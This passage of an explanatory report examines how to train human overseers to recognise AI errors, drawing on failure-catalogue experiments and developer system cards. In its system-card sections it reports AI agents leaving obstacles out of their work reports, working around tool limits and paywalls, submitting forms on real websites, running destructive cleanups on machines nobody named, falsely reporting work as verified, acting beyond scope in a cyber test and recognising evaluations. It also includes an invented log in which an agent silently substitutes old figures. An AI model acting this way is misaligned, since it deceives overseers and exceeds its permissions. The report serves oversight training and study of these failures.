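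The descriptions in the experiment covered every group of cases where the AI was weak. Each participant saw only one undescribed error, and Cabrera and colleagues do not say how often people caught it. They could have used the same materials to test whether descriptions narrow people's attention, by describing only the wrens to some participants and only the woodpeckers to others. If people who had read about the wrens accepted more wrong answers about woodpeckers than people who had the AI without descriptions, the descriptions would have narrowed their attention.

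### Errors that look safe

A later experiment comes closer to including the missing condition. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to guess whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as their age, education and working hours. Most saw the answers of an AI that was right 80% of the time. With each answer, one group also saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals, calculated from its measured errors.

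The AI got 8 of the 40 main items wrong. The researchers chose these 8 so that four had a figure below 80%, which signalled a possible error, and four had a higher figure, which was falsely reassuring. They compared people who saw the figures with people who saw only the AI's answers, which is the relevant comparison for narrowing. The table gives approximate rates implied by their statistical models for a 37-year-old who got 8 of the 10 practice items right.

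| Items | Followed the AI, answers only | Followed the AI, with accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, low figure (4 items) | 61% | 47% |
| AI wrong, high figure (4 items) | 85% | 91% |
| AI right (32 items) | 93% | 97% |

All three changes are statistically significant. The figures made people more likely to reject errors that carried a low figure and more likely to accept the others. The first effect was larger, so with equal numbers of both kinds, people caught more errors overall. At these rates, they would have caught fewer if less than about 30% of the errors had carried a low figure.

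Most of the benefit came from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The rates in the table imply that, on average, people with the figures accepted just over one more correct answer than people without them, but caught only about a third of an error more. Overall accuracy alone would have shown an improvement and hidden the fact that people with the figures also accepted more falsely reassuring errors.

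However, this isn't quite a test of listed and unlisted failures, because every item came with a figure. For these errors, the figure indicated that the AI was usually right about such people, which is probably more misleading than having no description at all, as with an unlisted failure.

Research on news headlines suggests that the absence of a warning can mislead people too. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines but not to others. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated how accurate each headline seemed on a scale from 0 to 1. False headlines averaged 0.220 when no headline had a warning, 0.187 when they had one themselves, and 0.229 when they had none but other false headlines did. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a large "FALSE" stamp and asked whether people would consider sharing each headline.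 People would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when there were no stamps, but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones when most of the others had a stamp.

Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader should react this way. A headline without a warning may have passed a check, so the lack of a warning is some evidence that the headline is true. When they also stamped verified headlines "TRUE", readers could tell that the remaining headlines were unchecked, and the effect disappeared.

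Overseers who think the developer tested the system thoroughly could likewise take a failure's absence from a catalogue as a sign that it is rare. The catalogue might avoid this by also listing what the developer tested and found reliable, so that overseers can see what nobody has tested. The headline experiments make this worth trying, but they involved no AI, and the participants had no job that depended on spotting errors.

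The same concern applies to tools that highlight the doubtful parts of an AI's text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents one such method, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted parts. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim in every answer, because the method then tends to measure little uncertainty. The researchers did not test whether users make this assumption.

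### Prompts and remembered lessons

In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the descriptions appeared on screen beside the items they applied to, so participants didn't have to remember them or recognise when they applied. An overseer who has studied a catalogue of failures has to do both, as did the drivers who had learned about lane keeping but left it on when the lane lines were faded. The results for on-screen prompts may therefore overstate what training can do.

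The prompts also relied on information that most real prompts could not use. The bird and satellite groups depended on what the picture actually showed, but in real use only the classifier's answer would be available. A prompt based on that answer would sometimes appear on the wrong picture or be missing from the right one.

People needed practice to use a description even when it was in front of them. Among those who saw descriptions, accuracy on the reviews rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or 18 points over the session. On birds, it rose by about half as much. On the reviews, people with descriptions started out about as accurate as people with AI alone and became more accurate than them only later. Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that reading a list once before starting work may achieve little. Training sessions built from a model's measured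 errors can include practice using descriptions.

A prompt might also narrow attention more than a remembered lesson does. When only some items carry a prompt, people may treat the items without one as safe. Someone who has only studied a list has no such cue and may stay a little wary throughout. None of these experiments compared the two methods.

One participant who had seen only the AI's bird identifications wrote that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could get the subtype wrong. That rule covers wrens and woodpeckers, and would also apply to similar species that no description mentioned. An entry this general would have higher coverage than a warning about two particular woodpeckers, but probably a lower error ratio.

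## Lessons built from an AI model's measured errors

Cabrera and colleagues scripted their AI's mistakes, so they knew exactly what to warn people about. The developer of a real model first has to find where it fails. One way is to run the model on test cases with known answers and look for patterns among its errors. Lessons built from such patterns have made people more accurate at one task but no better at another. In a third experiment, the lessons helped people predict a model's failures on most subjects but made their predictions much worse on a few.

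### From test results to a lesson

Stringham and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. Run the model on a set of test cases and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. Find groups of cases with many errors and describe each group in words, usually with the help of another AI model. A description might be "linear equations in one variable".
3. Turn each description into advice, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and teach it with practice questions and feedback.
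4. Test the people who took the lessons.

The first two stages produce a failure catalogue, and the test cases also give the coverage and error ratio of each entry. If the lessons don't help, the problem could be in any of the stages. The model's errors may be too scattered to describe, the descriptions may be wrong, people may not learn or use them, or the final test may measure the wrong thing.

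The advice in stage 3 is about when to use a model. An overseer usually gets the model's output either way, so they would apply the advice by checking some outputs more closely than others.

### Lessons that people wrote themselves

An early version of this approach had learners describe the AI's errors themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave online workers questions about Wikipedia passages, which they could answer themselves or hand to a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest.

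One group of 50 people first practised on nine questions, each from a different topic. After each question they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two related questions and a list of typical words, and then wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. During the test of 15 questions, they could see their notes but not the AI's answers. Another 50 people had no practice but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

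Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote lessons that matched the AI's real strengths and weaknesses. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too narrow, about the wrong feature or too broad, for example that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, based on how many words an answer shared with the correct one.

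| | Correct lessons | Incorrect lessons | All learners | No practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.8 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people handed to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The people with correct lessons scored 9 points higher than those with incorrect ones. The lessons may not have caused this difference, since careful people probably write better notes and answer more questions correctly. Overall, the learners did about as well as people who had no practice but could see the AI's answers.

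Even people with correct lessons were poor at choosing which questions to hand over to the AI. The AI was right on 7 of every 15 test questions, so someone who handed over questions at random would have scored about 47% on those questions. The people with correct lessons scored 53%, although their own notes were on screen beside each question. Like the drivers who knew about faded lane lines, they often did not use what they knew.

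This experiment is one of the few that can compare learners with an untaught group on both practised and unpractised topics, because two of the 11 topics never came up in practice. On the nine practised topics, learners scored 56.8 and untaught people 56.0. On the other two, learners scored 70.9 and untaught people 72.9, but the test had few questions on those topics, so the two-point loss is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. The untaught group's view of the AI's answers also makes the comparison less clear.

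### How IntegrAI chooses what to teach

Because half of the learners had failed to describe the AI's weak spots, the next version described them automatically. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IntegrAI, an algorithm that searches an embedding space for groups of cases in which people would do better if they changed how they use the AI. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a picture or text so that similar items get similar numbers. Pictures of empty roads at night, for example, lie close together in the embedding space.

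To find these regions, it needs to know how people use the AI without any lessons. For a task that involved spotting traffic lights in blurred pictures, Mozannar and colleagues had 25 people judge pictures alone and then with the AI. This gave them data on 400 pictures, and they trained a statistical model to predict what people would do with the rest. For any region, IntegrAI can then compare these habits with a simple rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore the AI":

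gain = (cases right if people follow the rule) − (cases right if people follow their habits)

Suppose a region contains 100 pictures of highways at night, and people get 70 right with their usual habits but would get 82 right if they ignored the AI. The rule "ignore the AI" then has a gain of 12. IntegrAI adds one region at a time, as long as the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too large, and the same rule is right for most of the cases in it.

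This differs from choosing the groups with the most errors as entries. IntegrAI leaves out a common failure if people already notice and correct it, as they did with the satellite pictures in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, because teaching it gains nothing. IntegrAI can also teach people to use the AI more where they distrust it without good reason.

A language model then writes a description of each region from a sample of cases inside and outside it. The first description is often too broad. In one example, the region contained night-time highways without cars, but the language model initially described only highways at night in various weather. The embedding space holds both pictures and text, so IntegrAI can search for counterexamples to the description. It found a busy city street outside the region that closely matched the description, and a highway inside the region that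 matched it poorly. The language model used these counterexamples to write a new description, and after another round the description specified that the highway was uncongested. In a separate test on a group of pictures that all contained an apple, the language model described the group as "fruit" when it was given only pictures from inside the group, and as "apple" when it was also given some from outside.

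### The human-AI card and the lessons

Before any lessons, everyone in the experiment saw a human-AI card, a short summary of the model modelled on the model cards that developers publish. It listed the AI's input and output, the source of its training data, what it was trained to do, its average accuracy (78%) and the average accuracy of people (72%). It also showed how accurate the AI was on some kinds of picture:

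| Kind of picture | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six or more traffic lights | 90% |
| Without traffic lights | 86% |
| Without cars | 83% |
| Not many pedestrians | 76% |
| Daylight or an overcast sky | 75% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |

The AI's clearest weakness was pictures with one to four traffic lights, but people could not tell whether a picture belonged to that group, because whether it contained a traffic light was the question they had to answer. The figures still imply that the AI missed traffic lights more often than it reported ones that weren't there, so its "no" deserved more doubt than its "yes". People had to work this out from the card, and a sentence stating it would have been easier to use.

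In each lesson, the learner judged a picture from one region with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then saw the region's description, the rule, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a gallery of other pictures from it. At the end, learners repeated every lesson they had got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with 50 people in each condition. In one, people judged 20 blurred road pictures. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. During the test, some people also saw an on-screen recommendation whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

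| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Card and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card and simpler lessons on other regions | 80.4% | Not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2%), and people took about two seconds less per picture. The accuracy gain is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 9 points. Everyone had seen the card, so the gain is on top of any benefit from that short written summary.

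It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. The simpler lessons had only the practice and feedback, on regions that another algorithm had found. People who took them scored 2.2 points lower than people who took the full lessons, a difference that could easily be chance. The descriptions for the traffic task were also vague. One, "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", fits almost any picture of a road. People probably learned more from judging pictures and seeing the results than from these descriptions.

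The results also don't show whether people caught more of the AI's errors, because the accuracy figures combine pictures the AI got right with pictures it got wrong. After the lessons, people pressed the button to use the AI's answer for 25.5% of pictures, up from 16.5%. So some of the gain in accuracy may have come from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers.

On the exam questions, the descriptions were mostly clearer (one was "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience"), but the lessons had no measurable effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, which warned people even without a lesson. People also did far worse on the questions than the AI, so they often could not find the right answer even if they knew that the AI's was probably wrong. The experiment could have missed a benefit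 of up to about 4 points.

MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* says that recommendations without lessons made people perform worse. This happened only on the exam questions, where accuracy fell by about 5 points and people took about 6 seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the traffic lights, recommendations alone raised accuracy by 4 points compared with neither lessons nor recommendations, but this difference was not significant either. Mozannar told MIT News that recommendations alone seem to confuse people, and that people also dislike being told what to do. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the two tasks had different results.

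### Whether a model's errors form teachable groups

Stringham and colleagues examined each stage in turn to find out why the lessons on exam questions had failed. They first checked whether language models make errors in groups large enough to be worth teaching. They searched MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each requires, for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5.

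GPT-4o had one such skill, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 had five, which together covered 37.6%. For GPT-3.5, a gain of 20 points on the listed failures would outweigh a loss of up to 12 points on its other errors. For GPT-4o, the same gain would outweigh a loss of only up to 2.5 points. But people would have to remember five entries for GPT-3.5 instead of one.

These figures leave out a skill with 0% accuracy, because Stringham and colleagues did not want an extreme case to skew the analysis. If the models really always failed at it, the skill would have made an ideal entry, because it would be easy to remember and would never cause a false alarm. But 0% accuracy can also mean that the test is faulty, so a developer would need to check such a group by hand before teaching it.

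Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the weak groups without seeing the labels. An AI judge, which agreed closely with a human judge, rated how well each description matched a known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the subject, while IntegrAI's ranged from 2.4 to 3.1. Also giving the methods the model's written reasoning improved some results and worsened others.

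Descriptions that scored 4 were usually good enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. A weak description can lead overseers to check the wrong problems. One known failure was multiplying and dividing fractions, but the closest match in one set of descriptions was fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction".

The test was lenient in two ways. Stringham and colleagues told most of the methods how many groups to look for, which a developer with a new model would not know. They also scored methods only on whether they found the known groups, so describing failures that did not exist did not lower a method's score.

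### Twenty people predict an AI's failures

In the last stage, Stringham and colleagues tested people using exam questions and IntegrAI's descriptions from the 2023 experiment. This time, participants read 20 questions and, instead of answering them, said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the AI's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same 20 questions again.

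After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants did better. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect by convention. Stringham and colleagues conclude that the lessons worked and that the earlier experiment had missed this because it measured how many questions people and the AI got right together.

The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the same questions a second time. Participants got no feedback on the test questions, which makes a large practice effect unlikely, but they had just heard what the researchers considered the right advice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried to recruit online workers, but in a pilot with six, many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task, and better instructions did not solve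 the problem. Overseers at work would be more motivated than online workers, but they may know less about language models than doctoral students.

The scoring is a bigger problem. According to the description of the test screen, an answer counted as correct if it was the option the lessons implied. The score therefore partly measured whether participants had understood and remembered the advice. That is necessary, but a lesson based on a wrong description of the AI's errors could also produce a high score.

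### Questions that no entry fits

Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was apparently "uncertain". Participants scored 0.00 on these questions before the lessons and 0.63 afterwards.

This jump probably accounts for most of the overall gain, which was 0.20 for participants without graduate training in computer science and 0.11 for those with it. An improvement of 0.63 on five of 20 questions raises the average score by 5 ÷ 20 × 0.63, or about 0.16. Before the lessons, participants could not have known that the researchers had a list of descriptions and wanted "uncertain" whenever none of them fitted. Participants did improve on most of the other subjects, but the effect on their ability to predict failures was probably smaller than the overall gain.

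The same result is more encouraging as evidence about unlisted failures. In 63% of cases, these participants said that they did not know, whereas people reassured by a list would be expected to assume that anything missing from it is safe. They had learned to do this from practice questions with feedback on when "uncertain" was the right choice. A course for overseers could easily copy this by including cases outside the catalogue and teaching people that the catalogue doesn't cover them. The experiment did not test whether people who feel uncertain then look hard enough to find an error.

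### Entries applied to the wrong questions

On four subjects, participants got worse at predicting failures.

| Subject | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
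| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Nearly all the subjects that improved were named in the descriptions, and none of the four that declined were. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied entries to questions they did not fit. For example, participants had learned that the AI does well on sociology, and a question about a moral scenario can look like sociology. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards, although the AI was likely to fail. Participants also seem to have treated statistics and machine learning questions as mathematics, which was listed in the lessons as a weakness, and stopped using the AI where it would have done well.

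The mistake about moral scenarios is more dangerous for an overseer because it leads people to trust wrong output. It came from an entry about a strength. Listing what an AI does well, as the research on news headlines suggests, is also risky because overseers may apply such entries to similar cases that nobody has tested. These entries therefore need clear limits, with examples of cases that look similar but fall outside them. The counterexamples that IntegrAI uses to refine its descriptions could serve as practice questions for teaching those limits.

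The numbers for each subject are small. The 16 predictions of failure on moral scenarios came from about 25 responses, and the figures for machine learning come from even fewer. Still, the drop on moral scenarios is too large to be chance alone, and it is direct evidence that a lesson about some kinds of case can make people worse at judging others. Participants misjudged the unlisted subjects by applying the wrong entry, whereas critics of catalogues usually worry that people will ignore what isn't listed.

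### Predicting an error or catching one

Stringham and colleagues prefer measuring how well people predict an AI's failures to measuring team accuracy, the share of questions that a person and an AI get right together. They reason that someone may know the AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who had seen the AI's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. When they rejected it, they found the right answer in only 28.9% of cases, so most of their correct rejections did not improve team accuracy.

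Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 answers right, and an overseer rejects 15 of the 25 wrong answers and 5 of the 75 correct ones. If the overseer then gives the right answer for 29% of the rejected wrong answers and 60% of the rejected correct ones, the team gets 70 + 4 + 3 = 77 answers right. The overseer has caught 60% of the errors, but team accuracy is only two points higher than if they had accepted every answer.

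Team accuracy can also rise when people simply agree with the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right on 75% of trials, people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so anything that made them more compliant would have improved the results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, argues that appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and follow only the right advice, so following an accurate system in everything does not qualify.

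Predicting failure also has weaknesses as a measure of oversight. The participants in the 20-person experiment saw only the questions, while an overseer sees the AI's output and has to decide whether it is wrong. A clinician may correctly predict that an AI scribe will make mistakes in notes from phone calls and still miss an invented examination in one of those notes. People also don't always act on what they know about a system's record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants learned that a language model had argued for the wrong answer in four rounds in a row, yet it persuaded them as often as a model that had been right in all four. Their reliance fell to around chance only if they were also very confident in their own answer beforehand.

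The right measure of a lesson depends on what the person can do about an error. If they have to give the final answer, team accuracy matters. If they decide which outputs to check, predicting failures is useful. Most overseers can also stop an output or pass it to someone else, so catching an error is valuable even when they can't correct it. For them, researchers should count hits and false alarms, with separate hit rates for failures the lesson listed and failures it didn't. None of the experiments with measured errors reports all of these numbers.

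### Newer models

No published experiment seems to have taught people the measured errors of a 2026 model. The lessons on exam questions were about GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the analysis of school mathematics was GPT-4o. Current models get far fewer such questions wrong, so groups with an error ratio of 0.5 are likely to be rarer. A catalogue for a current model may have to include failures that happen in at most one case in 20, which will be harder to learn from experience and easier to dismiss.

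*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether models can solve elementary tasks every time, across repeated runs and small variations. Models from several companies still fail some tasks that people find easy, including tasks about identifying colours, even though AI now contributes to research-level mathematics. Few people would guess these weaknesses from how well the models do on hard problems, which is a good reason to teach overseers about them.

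Finding failures has also become cheap. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automatic search that costs less than $0.10 for each test case it finds that models often get wrong. But developers can use the same cases to repair a model. When the researchers retrained two models on the failures they had found, both improved on error-prone questions and did about as well as before on general ones. This is more hopeful than the practitioners' accounts that Cabrera and colleagues cite, in which one repair caused new failures. If repairs like this work reliably, developers will fix many of the failures that are easiest to describe, and those left in the catalogue will tend to be harder to describe.

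Lessons can also go out of date without notice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well leading models apply rules that have exceptions. When the researchers repeated some of the tests six weeks later with the same prompts, several results had changed, although no company had announced a new version. A version number on a catalogue entry is therefore not enough to show that the entry is still true. An employer would have to rerun the test cases before each round of training and tell overseers who took an earlier course which entries no longer apply.

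## Model cards and system cards as training material

The lessons on traffic lights and exam questions began with hundreds of test cases with known answers. Few employers have such cases for the AI systems they buy, but they do have the developer's account of a model's problems, published as a model card or, for the largest models, a system card. An employer who wants to train overseers on a new model will probably start with that document, but has to rework it before overseers can use it.

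### From short cards to long ones

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany each trained model and describe its intended uses, test results and limits. The card would break down the results by group and by condition, because a single average can hide a group for which the model does badly. This breakdown provides half of a catalogue entry by linking a condition to an error rate. The human-AI card in the traffic-light experiment followed the same idea.

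System cards cover far more than model cards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time, which tests whether a model does things that its developers and users don't want. The assessment made the cards more relevant to overseers, who need to know what a model does wrong on its own as well as what bad actors could do with it.

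The cards also grew longer. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages. Someone who supervises a coding agent (software that writes and runs code in many steps) would mostly want pages 26 to 30 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those pages cover deception in coding tasks, a broken search tool and misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments. That card's main text continues past page 70.

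One card may not be enough, either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, describes its safety approach as largely the same as in two earlier cards. Developers also report failures between releases, and an employer who reads only the card would miss those reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes itself as part of an effort to publish more reports besides the cards.

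### What an overseer can learn from the descriptions

The table shows how OpenAI describes four behaviours of its recent models. The descriptions come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, its *Safety overview* (2026) of the same model, the model's release post, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November announcement of the model's successors.

| Behaviour | Conditions | Visible sign | Rate |
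|---|---|---|---|
| Follows malicious instructions from a third party | The instructions are in content that the agent reads | The agent does more than the user asked | 0.21% in an automated test, down from 3.77% |
| Takes destructive or unauthorised actions | Browsing and office work | Lost data, transactions nobody approved | "Significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Acts on a target outside its authorised scope | A difficult or impossible task | Activity on another target | 0%, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
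| Leaves obstacles out of its report | Something blocks the work, such as a missing file | None in the report itself | More often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests |

The conditions are fairly clear, but two of the four rates are only comparisons with an earlier model. A developer can use a comparison to judge whether its work is succeeding, but an overseer deciding how closely to read a report needs to know how often the failure happens. None of these short descriptions suggests a check that the overseer could make.

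Comparisons can also become more alarming as others repeat them. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, quotes a headline from the news site The New Stack that the model is "twice as likely to hide coding failures". He points out that the headline omits which model it was compared with, and that a rare event is still rare when it happens twice as often.

Single incidents can be easier to teach than rates, though they don't show how common a failure is. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which the model ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines (simulated computers) that the user had not named. In another, it changed a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although the work had not been done. From these cases, supervisors can learn to compare the machines an agent changed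 with the ones in the request, and to rerun calculations it reports as verified.

### Two entries

The GPT-6.2 omissions and the behaviour in Anthropic's October report are good material for a catalogue, because both can happen in ordinary office work.

Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing the GPT-6.2 system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit "known obstacles" when reporting their work. OpenAI groups this with deception, in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) called "Blocker Deception". Overseers don't need to decide whether a model meant to deceive them, because a report that doesn't mention that a file was missing misleads its reader either way.

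Anthropic's report covers four kinds of unintended action by Claude: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required an access token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found that the known cases had minimal effects.

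| Part of the entry | GPT-6.2 omits an obstacle | Claude works around a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Reports on a task without mentioning what blocked part of it | Gets past a limit instead of stopping |
| Conditions | A missing file or similar obstacle | Data behind a token or fee, limits on a tool |
| Visible sign | A failed step in the log that no later step solved and the report does not mention | A refusal in the log, then success by another route |
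| Frequency | More often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests | Measure it in the employer's own logs |
| Action | Return the work and ask for what is missing | Check whether the route was permitted, and stop the task if it was not |

The signs and actions are inferences from the behaviour. An employer would have to infer them in the same way and test them on real logs.

The entry on omissions also has to name the tool, because a version number doesn't show which software the model runs in. OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce omissions. A company that runs the same model in its own software, without those instructions, should expect more omissions than a company that uses Codex.

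### An exercise with a log and a report

Suppose an agent has to combine the June sales of three regions into a summary with a chart. This is its (invented) log:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the northern file | Success |
| 2. Open the southern file | Failed: no such file |
| 3. Open the western file | Success |
| 4. Draw the chart | Failed: software library missing |
| 5. Install the library and draw the chart again | Success |
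| 6. Use May's figures for the south | Success |
| 7. Write the summary | Success |

The agent's final report states that the summary is complete and covers all three regions.

The learner marks steps 2 and 4 as failed and looks for a later step that fixed each problem. Step 5 fixed the chart, so the report did not have to mention it. No later step recovered the missing file, and the agent filled the gap with old figures without saying so. The learner should return the summary and ask for the southern file.

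Someone who read only the report would have found nothing wrong with it. Owen makes a related point about coding agents, whose users often start a long task, do something else and come back to a summary.

The wording of the sign matters a good deal. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks have a failed step somewhere in the log. The agent solved the problem in 250 of these, failed and said so in 30, and failed without saying so in 20. If overseers learn "a failed step" as the sign, the error ratio is 20 ÷ 280, or 0.07, and they will soon tire of looking. If they learn "a failed step that no later step solved", the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. In this case the more precise sign still covers all 20 omissions, but it takes longer to apply.

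A program could list the failed steps and leave the overseer to judge which ones mattered, but it would miss obstacles that the log does not record as failures. For example, a search that finds nothing because the tool is broken may be logged as a success.

One log is not enough for a course, but forty might be if four omit an obstacle, four report one openly, ten contain a failure that the agent solved, four contain another kind of error, such as a wrong total, and the rest are fine. The open reports and solved failures test whether learners have become suspicious of every setback, and the other errors test whether they still look for anything besides omitted obstacles. Learners should not know how many errors of each kind to expect, because pilots did much worse on familiar emergencies that came unannounced.

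With only four omissions, one miss lowers a learner's hit rate by 25 percentage points. The results therefore provide little information about one person's skill, and the employer would have to pool those of many learners to find out whether the course works.

Owen recommends that programmers run the tests themselves and look first at any changes to the test files. This does not depend on the agent's honesty or on a list of its failures. It would expose both an obstacle that broke the code but that the agent did not mention, and a test that the agent had weakened to make it pass. Where such a check exists, it is probably more useful than the catalogue entry.

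### A workaround can look like a solution

The lesson on omitted obstacles teaches people to pass a failed step if a later step solved the problem. A workaround looks the same in the log, because Claude meets a limit, tries something else and gets the data. An overseer who had taken only that lesson would see a failure followed by a success and move on, perhaps faster than someone with no training.

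In this way, a lesson on one failure could hide another, much as the lesson on sociology misled people about moral scenarios.

The remedy is for the overseer to ask whether a later step solved the problem by permitted means, not just whether it solved it. That requires the overseer to know what the agent was allowed to do, so the employer has to write this down. Learners could then practise on pairs of logs in which the steps look much alike and only the permissions differ. For example, in one log a public website is down and the agent finds the same table on another public site, while in the other a website requires payment and the agent gets the table without paying.

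A log also comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as Claude submitting a form to a real organisation. If the catalogue lists a failure of this kind, the agent should be required to ask for approval before taking such an action. In these cases, the catalogue is useful mainly to whoever sets the agent's permissions.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and left out some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible, but it means an employer will have to invent the examples for its course. Published accounts of agents' failures, especially the more serious ones, will often be vague for this reason.

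### Test rates and rates at work

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI warns that the error rates on its difficult safety prompts do not represent average use, because it built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, since the tests, graders and policies change. An employer therefore cannot track a failure over time by comparing scores from different cards.

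Test conditions can differ greatly from ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model internet access, and the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general models were off. After similar incidents in other tests, Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. A catalogue of failures would therefore badly mislead office workers if it told them to expect this behaviour in one task out of five.

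Tests can also make a model look better than it is. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail more often in use than its card suggests. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's blog that the evaluation scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and users who choose another setting may get worse results. In the same article, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford say that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

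The 0% for acting outside the authorised scope needs similar care, because it doesn't give an employer reason to delete every entry on overstepping. OpenAI designed that test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, GPT-6 Astra still received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because the flags cover many kinds of behaviour.

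Employers can estimate how often a failure occurs in their own work by thoroughly checking a random sample of finished tasks. If the sample contains no failures, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of tasks checked, a standard approximation to the 95% upper confidence limit. After 300 checks with no failures, the failure could still occur in up to 1% of tasks overall.

OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication to say more about these limits, including that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Trainers could put that sentence at the top of a catalogue to guard against the false reassurance seen with news headlines.

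### Failures too rare to practise on

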